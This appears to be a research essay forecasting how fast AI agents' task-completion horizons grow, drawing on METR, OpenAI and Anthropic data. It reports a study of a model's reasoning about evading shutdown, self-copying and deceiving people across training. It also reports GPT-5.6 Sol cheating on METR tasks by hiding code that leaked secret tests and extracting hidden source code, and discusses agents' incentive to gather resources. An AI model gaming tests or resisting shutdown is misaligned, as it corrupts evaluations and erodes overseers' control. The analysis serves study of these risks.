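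When agents use tools, it is similarly hard to tell how much each action contributed to the outcome. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, describe this as a major bottleneck in training on long interactions. Their method works backward from the outcome to identify which actions mattered. Long episodes will become more practical as such methods improve. These two papers are about how well models learn, so they can show which kind of training is becoming feasible but not which goals it produces.

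*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability come before reliable performance on long tasks, and tests these abilities with simple, automatically generated exercises. Scores on an adaptability exercise borrowed from developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems. Three other exercises had correlations above 0.8. This fits Soares's claim that success at long tasks depends on recovering when things change. However, more capable models tend to do better on most tests, which could produce much of the correlation. A model can also adapt well in pursuit of whatever goal the exercise sets.

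Alparslan and colleagues come closest to measuring goals during training. They tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, at 16 stages of its training. The first stage came after it had learned from example answers. It then trained on people's preferences between answers, and finally on tasks such as mathematics and coding whose answers software can check. At each stage they gave it the same 76 scenarios, which involved behavior such as evading shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people, and another model judged whether its responses showed that kind of reasoning.

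The share of responses showing such reasoning rose from 25.0 percent at the start to 38.2 percent after the training on preferences. It peaked at 46.1 percent at step 200 of the reinforcement learning, then fell to 22.4 percent by step 800 and 11.8 percent in the finished model. Between the start and the finished model, the reasoning disappeared in 13 scenarios and appeared in three. In a larger version of the model, the share also fell overall, from 35.5 percent to 22.4 percent.

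The fall is better supported than the rise. A second judge agreed with the original one on 88 percent of the finished model's responses but on only 55 percent of those at the peak, little better than chance. Alparslan and colleagues found that the harmful tone of some scenarios didn't explain the pattern. However, they cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, which may have distorted the results. If later versions of the model had learned to think for longer before answering, some responses might have been cut off before the part that would have counted against the model.

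These results are evidence against a simple version of the third view, in which any training for success steadily makes a model more interested in power. They are much weaker evidence about Soares's version, because software could check the answers to the training tasks at once, and the tasks probably contained few of the real-world surprises that his argument depends on. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards tied to each task may narrow a model's behaviour, and that broader kinds of reinforcement learning could have a different effect. They also caution that a response that reasons about avoiding shutdown doesn't establish that the model has that goal. A model could also stop writing such responses without losing the goal, though a model this small probably isn't deliberately hiding one.

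## How fast the tasks agents can complete are getting longer

All three answers to the forecasting question are based on the assumption that agents will keep getting better at long tasks, but they differ on what people and the models themselves will do with that ability. Most of the evidence for this assumption comes from METR's time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take skilled humans. The best models' horizons grew from seconds in 2019 to about a working week in November 2026.

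### How METR turns human hours into a horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people to do it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

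Next, METR connects a model to software that lets it use tools, and runs the model six times on every task. METR uses automatic checks and human reviewers to look for runs in which the model cheated, and normally marks those runs as failures.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped line that stays between 0 and 1. In the steps listed in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, so the distance from one hour to two is the same as the distance from ten to twenty. The curve has this form:

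P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled human needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same curve, as the shorter task length at which the chance of success is 80%.

In February 2026, before correcting a mistake in its calculations, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. These two points imply a gentle slope, with a β of about 0.53. On that curve, the model would succeed on about 77% of tasks a tenth as long as its 50% horizon and about 23% of tasks ten times as long. So a model can sometimes finish tasks much longer than its 50% horizon and fail much shorter ones.

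Some tasks of the same length are also much harder for a model than others. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon it had put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning failed tasks therefore helps less than it would if every attempt were a coin toss. Three coin tosses would produce at least one success 87.5 percent of the time, but three attempts with GPT-5's pattern, assuming even odds on the mixed third, would do so only 62.5 percent of the time.

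### What counts as a long task

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks. METR took them from RE-Bench and HCAST, two existing sets of tasks for testing agents, and from its own set of shorter software tasks. Each task is self-contained, has clear instructions, and can be scored automatically. The human completion times are for someone new to the work, such as a freelancer or a new hire. An employee who already knew the project would probably be faster.

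The parts of a long task also have to depend on each other. METR's typical task of several hours resembles debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier fixes can understand. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

This rule explains how Claude could port Bun in May 2026, when METR could say only that the best models' horizons were above 16 hours. Sumner's estimate of the human work comes to about 6,000 hours, but the copies of Claude could divide much of it by file, so METR would probably count the port as many shorter tasks plus the work of fitting the pieces together. Time horizons can therefore understate how much bounded work people can already delegate, provided somebody can divide it up.

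### The trend since 2019

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. In the first version of the suite, which had 170 tasks, the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) reports a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, one of the best models of that spring.

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and reran 14 models. Five of them show the growth, with the 95 percent intervals:

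| Model | 50% horizon in minutes | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

Changing the tasks alone moved the estimates considerably. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. Lower estimates for earlier models and higher ones for later models made the trend steeper, so the doubling time for models since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Across all models since 2019, the horizon still doubled every 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the oldest models.

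METR updated the measure again on 20 November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old one, as well as some more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. Citing The Information, the journalist Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

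These two figures fit METR's earlier ones. METR published its 320-minute result for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, eleven months before the update. Growing from that to 40 hours takes 2.9 doublings, or one every 3.8 months. The comparison is rough, because the suite has changed and the 320-minute result predates the March correction, but the agreement makes a large error in either press figure less likely.

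### Why the newest horizons are so uncertain

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's suite, which left few tasks for finding its upper limit. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

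The January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. It used estimates for the rest, so the top of the scale, where the newest models are, is the part least based on measured human work. Timing people on such long tasks is expensive, since having several experts try a week-long task means paying each of them for a week and discarding the attempts that fail.

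In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous poster on LessWrong, carried the uncertainty about how long the tasks take people through METR's calculations. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Counting the people who tried and failed would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, and doing so could change the doubling time as well.

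Cheating has an even larger effect. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In some tasks the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with such runs:

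| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals more than 16 months of progress. The usual rule of counting cheating as failure seems right for deciding what to delegate, because a customer who wants a working program gains nothing from an agent that finds the answer key. The rule may still understate what the model can do, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to finish it honestly.

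Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) questions the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without that assumption. Tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose almost in a straight line elsewhere. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so part of the fast growth since 2024 may come from many similarly hard tasks becoming solvable at about the same time. Today's horizons are well past that stretch, which is a reason to prefer the slower doubling times for projections.

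### When a working month or a working year would arrive

If growth stays exponential, the time agents need to reach a given task length is the number of doublings required multiplied by the doubling time. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target length to the current one. From 40 hours, a working month of 167 hours is 2.1 doublings away and a working year of 2,000 hours is 5.6. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, agents would reach those lengths in about 7 and 20 months.

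METR argues for an exponential because it fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR had also seen no sign of growth slowing, though it notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential too. A slowdown could therefore come with little warning.

The dates at 80% reliability depend on the gap between the two horizons. METR finds that both have grown at very similar rates, so a fixed gap means a fixed delay. For Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the 50% horizon was about 14 times the 80% one, which is 3.8 doublings. If the newest models have the same gap, they complete tasks of only about three hours at 80%. The table counts from 20 November 2026 and uses the doubling times that METR or the press has given:

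| Doubling time | Working month, 50% | Working year, 50% | Working month, 80% | Working year, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | May 2027 | April 2028 | April 2028 | March 2029 |
| 3.6 months (November update) | July 2027 | July 2028 | August 2028 | September 2029 |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | August 2027 | November 2028 | December 2028 | April 2030 |
| 196 days (models since 2019) | December 2027 | November 2029 | January 2030 | December 2031 |

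At all four growth rates, agents would reach a time horizon of one working year at 50% reliability before 2030, the end of the forecasting period. At 80% reliability, they would reach it after 2030 under two of the rates. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is uncertain, because GPT-4's 50% horizon was only about 6.5 times its 80% horizon, a smaller ratio than the one used in the table. With GPT-4's ratio, 80% reliability would come about ten months after 50% at the November rate, compared with nearly fourteen months in the table.

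The dates depend less on the starting horizon than on the doubling time. If the true horizon today is 2.3 times higher or lower than 40 hours, as in ErnestScribbler's test, each date in the November row moves by about four months. A change in the doubling time moves later dates more. Using 196 days instead of 89 delays the working-month date by seven months and the working-year date by twenty.

These dates apply to the kind of task METR tests, and there are reasons to expect real work to lag behind. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR timed too few people and that they were not representative enough. It also quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones: they involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource and seldom penalize mistakes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data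 that agents handle much shorter tasks in practice. METR's own judgment tasks also showed a gap between models and people.

### Evidence that progress could speed up

Progress could also be faster than in the table if AI systems help build their successors. Four METR researchers studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. They saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but had changed their minds about bottlenecks several times during the study. Anthropic's staff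 estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access and free use of their models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained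 that the published version "is missing too much". The doubling estimate deserves some weight because METR's researchers saw the data, but only METR and Anthropic know how strong that data is.

Time horizons don't yet show a speed-up. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November is slightly slower than the 89 days METR calculated in January, although the different suites make the comparison unreliable. This is possibly because the chart covers public models, while the Anthropic study included unreleased ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. Agents inside the company may therefore be ahead of any on the chart, and its staff could be delegating longer tasks than its customers can.

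A modest speed-up would mostly change the later dates. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, agents would still be about 7 months from completing tasks the length of a working month, but they would be 16 months from completing tasks the length of a working year, instead of 20.

### What a longer horizon means for objectives

Suppose that in 2028 agents become able to complete tasks that take a person a working year, and people start delegating bounded tasks of that length. In the earlier example of an agent that can spend time preparing to work faster, an agent trying to finish a 40-unit job as soon as possible prepares for about 8 steps, and one with a 2,000-unit job prepares for 180. The longer job increases the incentive to gather resources, even though no one has set an open-ended objective. But an agent trying to produce as much as possible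 in 2,000 steps would prepare for 990 of them.

METR's measure can't capture that difference. METR includes a task only if it can estimate how long a person would take and a computer can test the result. An objective with no completion point, such as generating profits until further notice, meets neither condition. A standing mandate made up of small jobs, like the one to fix whatever Bun's fuzzer finds, would appear on METR's scale as a series of short tasks, even if it lasted for years.

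People can also give agents open-ended objectives long before the agents are good at long tasks. When Anthropic's office shop opened, the best models on METR's chart had time horizons of one or two hours. A model with a longer horizon might have run the shop better, but the objective would have been the same.

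## Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended work

METR's time horizons have grown on tasks whose results a computer can test. Much of the work a company might give an agent with a standing mandate can't be tested this way. No program can check whether the agent picked the right product to develop or the most promising experiment to run. If agents improve much more slowly at this sort of work, owners may keep it for themselves even after agents can finish programming tasks that would take a person a working month.

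Press reports often call such work "open-ended", but whether anyone can check a result is separate from whether the objective has a completion point. All four combinations exist:

| | Success is quick and clear to check | Success is a matter of judgment, or shows only later |
|---|---|---|
| Completion point | Port Bun so that all tests pass | Design a new test of AI abilities |
| No completion point | Keep making a program faster | Keep choosing a laboratory's research directions |

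### Why checkable tasks are easier to train on

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scorer grades each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely, so training needs a huge number of scores. Software can test a fix to a program in seconds, but somebody has to read a proposal for a research project. Suppose training takes 1,375 steps, as it did for the small model that Alparslan and colleagues followed, and each step uses 1,000 attempts. At half an hour per proposal, expert readers would need 687,500 hours, or about 340 working years.

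Expert readers also make mistakes. A reader who picks the better of two proposals 60 percent of the time favors it by a margin of only 20 points (60 minus 40), compared with 100 for a reader who is always right. The model then needs roughly 25 times as many comparisons to learn the same thing (1 divided by 0.2 squared). More comparisons can overcome random errors but not a bias that the readers share, so if they all like confident prose, the model will learn to write confidently.

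When it takes a year to learn whether a research direction was right, training AI to choose good directions has the same problem Carlsmith raised about training on a year's profit. Developers would have to reward somebody's forecast of success instead of the actual result.

The evidence so far fits this account. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports striking gains from reasoning models in fields where answers are easy to verify. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that harder-to-verify work may not have seen the same speed-up. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark on which models can't use external tools, but it had too little early data to detect a change reliably. Some of the difference may come from developers'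 deliberate focus on programming and mathematics, though they may have chosen those fields partly because the answers are easy to check.

People who delegate open-ended work to an agent have trouble judging the results. They can check a bug fix by running the tests, but if they ask the agent to choose next year's projects, they can't tell a good choice from a merely plausible one until next year. They also have less reason to trust the agent with such choices, because its developer had the same trouble scoring them in training.

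### Two tests of judgment

METR has begun to test judgment directly. According to Newsroom America, the November update by Kinniment and colleagues included a task in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments, and did so less well than people.

Models are improving at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. A design can presumably clear that bar without being useful, since METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Most people would also struggle to design an evaluation that METR's specialists wanted to use, so models that fail at this might still make ordinary business decisions well. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain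 hard to establish.

The result on philosophical arguments could matter for other open-ended work. Developers could save those 340 years of reading by having a model judge the attempts, and they could then train models on essays, plans and proposals as easily as on code. But if the judging model judges less well than people, models trained on its judgments will learn a worse standard. Philosophy may be an unusually hard case, because philosophers also disagree about which arguments are good.

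Both of METR's tasks end when the model hands in a design or a score. They test skills that some standing mandates would require, but not whether a model could carry out such a mandate for months.

### Success on OpenAI's own research tasks

Unlike METR's tasks, those in OpenAI's records come from employees who needed the work done. In its November report, OpenAI estimates that between March and October, the rate at which agents completed research tasks on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

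The rates vary widely with the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT. Some of the categories may overlap:

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
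| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Checkability explains little of this order. Agents succeed least often at code for running models, even though tests can show whether it works and how fast it is. They do much better at communication, where it is harder to judge whether a message is well written. The tasks probably also differ in difficulty and length. Hard-to-check work may be graded more generously, because a summary that omits something important can still read well, while broken code fails visibly. TechRadar reports that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that people must spend a lot of effort correcting.

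OpenAI's method may also leave out some of the least checkable work. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, estimated how long a person would have taken, and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents do worse on the excluded tasks, the published success rates are too high. OpenAI updated its method for November.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed the tasks they give agents. Success rates could rise without any improvement in the models if researchers have learned what agents do well, but the rates would understate the improvement if researchers have become more ambitious. Watching a training run can take a person hours but is comparatively easy for an agent, and agents did notably more of it over the first eight months of the year. More monitoring among the long tasks would raise their success rate even if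 agents had not improved.

### How far workplace horizons fall below benchmark ones

Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmark charts are badly misleading about what agents can do. At an 80 percent success rate, he puts the workplace horizon at about nine minutes for Google's agents and 16 minutes for OpenAI's, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. The benchmark horizons he compares these with are 41 and 33 times as long, or about six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI.

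Those benchmark horizons are projections. The longest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. He extrapolates beyond that with a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles for every five points on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Using the measured four hours instead would give gaps of about 27 for Google and 15 for OpenAI, but it would compare an older model with newer workplace data. Four hours is also longer than the three hours that Claude Opus 4.6's ratio implied for the newest models, so the 80% reliability dates calculated from that ratio may be too late.

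The workplace and benchmark figures also measure slightly different things. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than the newcomers whose times METR uses. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, and the full factor of ten applies, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about 3.3. Long horizons in one kind of work don't reliably predict long horizons in another. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) reported that horizons were about as long in mathematics as in software but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight.

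Some of METR's own remarks support Naam's complaint that benchmarks favour cut-and-dried work. Witkin quotes METR as acknowledging that automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". In its January note, METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Tasks chosen that way will tend to show fast progress, because they leave out work that models will take longer to become able to do.

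Ratios between horizons can also exaggerate differences in ability. Fithian found that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, and both of Naam's workplace horizons fall in that range. If workplace tasks behave the same way, a small improvement could raise Google's workplace horizon from nine minutes to half an hour. On a logarithmic scale, that would close about a third of the gap between Google's workplace and benchmark horizons, and the same improvement would close about a fifth of OpenAI's gap.

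For a forecast to 2030, the growth of workplace horizons matters more than the present gap. If they doubled every 3.6 months, as benchmark horizons reportedly do, they would cover a 33-fold gap in about a year and a half. But Naam says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark extrapolations predict. OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. Fitting METR's curve to the two task lengths in March and October, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their midpoints, gives these estimates:

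| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | About 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About a year and a half |

At 50% success, horizons on workplace tasks are growing almost as fast as those on benchmarks. At 80% success, they have hardly changed. This supports Naam, but the 80% estimate is a long extrapolation because all four success rates are below 50%. On these estimates, agents have become much more likely to finish long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. A shift toward long but easy jobs, such as monitoring, would produce the same pattern.

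Not everyone draws Naam's conclusion from this evidence. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* cites Naam's chart to answer a critic who argued that exponential growth on several measures, including METR's, suggests very short timelines. The press also reports disagreement about how to interpret the gap. Benchmarks may better show what a model can do when it has a clear request and everything it needs. The workplace data seems more relevant for predicting delegation, because it describes the requests people make, including vague ones.

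### Which mandates agents could take on

Among objectives with no completion point, the easiest to delegate are probably streams of short jobs whose failures are quick to notice, such as monitoring training runs or fixing the bugs that Bun's fuzzer finds. An agent that succeeds at 79 percent of monitoring jobs would complete ten in a row only about 9 percent of the time, if failures were independent. An owner could accept that if an alarm went off whenever a run crashed, but not if a missed problem could ruin weeks of training unnoticed.

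Agents may be bad at improving a measured quantity, even though such work is easy to check and has no natural end. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 per run to cut it further. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people spend about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain, so they would gain about 4 percent for $10,000.

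The project's maintainer thought that about 70 percent of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but many weren't very original. Finding the next improvement takes inventiveness even when the score is clear. METR also estimated that the best agent was more cost-effective than people on budgets up to about $3,300. A project's owner might therefore have an agent look for small improvements indefinitely and keep people on the larger ones.

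Agents seem much further from being able to choose research directions, though it is hard to tell whether they lack the ability or are rarely asked to. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write, but this is weak evidence of how well they would plan, because researchers may seldom ask them to. METR did ask its models to design evaluations, which is related work, so its results are better evidence of a lack of ability.

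Agents may start to influence research directions before anyone asks them to set those directions. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that researchers working on the first stage of GPT-6.2 Astra's training developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on the same stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had attributed all the central ideas to people. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring did the same for both models.

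Running a business falls between these cases, because profit is easy to count but a year's profit arrives slowly and depends partly on luck. But people sometimes delegate work to AI even when it lacks the ability to do it well, as Luna's shop shows.

The difficulty of checking results therefore seems likely to delay people from delegating research strategy more than from delegating money-making. Delegating easily checked work first wouldn't remove an agent's incentive to gather resources. An agent told to keep making a program faster would benefit from a larger computing budget next year, even if its owner could measure its progress every evening.

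## What people hand to agents today

The requests people already make are better evidence of where delegation is heading than guesses about what they might later trust an agent with. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published results from their own logs of these requests, covering how long agents run, who makes the decisions and how long a person would have needed for the work. Neither company sorts requests by whether they have a completion point. The best evidence on open-ended tasks comes from cases in which somebody has told an agent to keep going, from a daily email summary to the shop with a three-year lease.

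### How long agents run before they stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two sources of data. The first is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from beginning to end. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that customers built on its models. The tool calls cover many more kinds of work, but Anthropic can't link one call to the next, so it can't tell how long any customer's agent ran. Claude classified the data, and privacy rules kept staff from checking its labels against the underlying records, though they tested its labeling on internal data where they could.

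Anthropic measures how long Claude Code works in a single turn, from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Only the very longest turns changed much. The 99.9th percentile, a length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic says it may have fallen because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, or because people returning from their holidays replaced hobby projects with more tightly defined work. The newsletter Latent Space describes a rebound after the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

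The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious requests explain part of the rise. It concludes that people give models less autonomy than the models can handle. For contrast, it cites METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable.

A turn's length is an even worse guide to how far ahead an objective reaches, because it depends partly on the model's speed and on how often Claude stops to ask something. Anthropic sells a faster mode that produces output at 2.5 times the speed, which could cut a 45-minute turn to about 18 minutes for the same request. An accountant planning a firm's pension payments for the next thirty years might do it in a few hundred turns of less than a minute each. An agent with a standing mandate to check a server for five seconds every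 hour works two minutes a day, or about 12 hours a year, and would appear in the data as thousands of trivial runs.

The February study is more informative about supervision. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That seems plausible, but people who distrust agents probably stop using them long before their 750th session, which would raise the rate of automatic approval among experienced users even if nobody changed how they supervise.

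Claude also limits its own turns by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

Among customers' tool calls, 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds. But customers may review work later, where Anthropic can't see it, which would make the true share higher. A person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest goals and 67 percent on complex ones.

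The 0.8 percent is a rate per action, so the chance of at least one irreversible action grows as runs get longer. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55 percent chance of taking at least one. They surely aren't, since an agent that answers customers sends many emails and one that edits code may send none. Still, an agent with no stopping point will probably take an irreversible action eventually.

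### Who decides what counts as done

Anthropic's second study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), looks at decisions instead of duration. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, a classifier lists the meaningful decisions and credits each to the user or to Claude. It separates planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) from execution decisions (such as which files to change). On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

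Deciding what counts as done means setting a completion point, so this is some evidence that people usually set one themselves. The evidence is indirect because Anthropic doesn't report that decision separately, and Claude's share of it could be small or large. The study also covers only one session at a time, and a typical session has about four turns. Someone who opens a new session every morning to keep a website running would appear to set many small, finished tasks.

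Claude took about 16 actions per turn when it made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions, and about eight when users made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions. So people who hand over the planning also check in less often, but 16 actions is still a short stretch of work.

Anthropic also estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace by comparing it with real job postings. The average rose 27 percent between October and April. The estimates are coarse, and a task can become more valuable without becoming longer. But if price tracked the hours a person would need, the average task would take nearly a year and a half to double in length at that rate, while METR's horizons were doubling every few months.

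The study leaves out non-interactive use, in which Claude runs on a schedule or inside other software. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity and wants to measure it next. The omission matters a great deal here because an ongoing assignment is more likely to run that way than in a conversation. The finding that people do most of the planning comes only from sessions with a person present.

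Later figures come from Anthropic's study of its own staff, which Inc. Russia summarised in October. By that account, agents' combined working hours passed people's in March and were six times as many by August. Agents spent 80 percent of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to answer, so if the agent hours include the waiting, six hours of agent time contain about 1.2 hours of work. The share of interactive sessions spent managing agents rose from 10 to 22 percent. By the study's estimate, even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produced that day. Carlsmith predicted that this kind of pressure would lead people to drop their checks, though staff could also cope by asking for less to read.

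### Longer requests to Codex

OpenAI's data on Codex measures requests by how long they would take a person, which makes it a better test of whether people are delegating longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) sorts users into individuals, people with accounts through an organisation, and OpenAI workers. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Fewer than 1 percent of the individuals active on ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the latest four weeks, compared with 17.3 percent of organisational users and nearly everyone at OpenAI.

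A classifier estimated how long an experienced person would need for each request. By May, 70.2 percent of individual Codex users had made at least one request estimated at more than an hour, up from 35.4 percent in December. The share with a request estimated at more than eight hours reached 25.6 percent, which Johnston and colleagues call a nearly tenfold increase since the start of the year. Vaughan (2026), in a post also titled *The Shift to Agentic AI*, gives the starting share as 2.1 percent. That would make the increase about twelvefold, so the two accounts may start from different dates.

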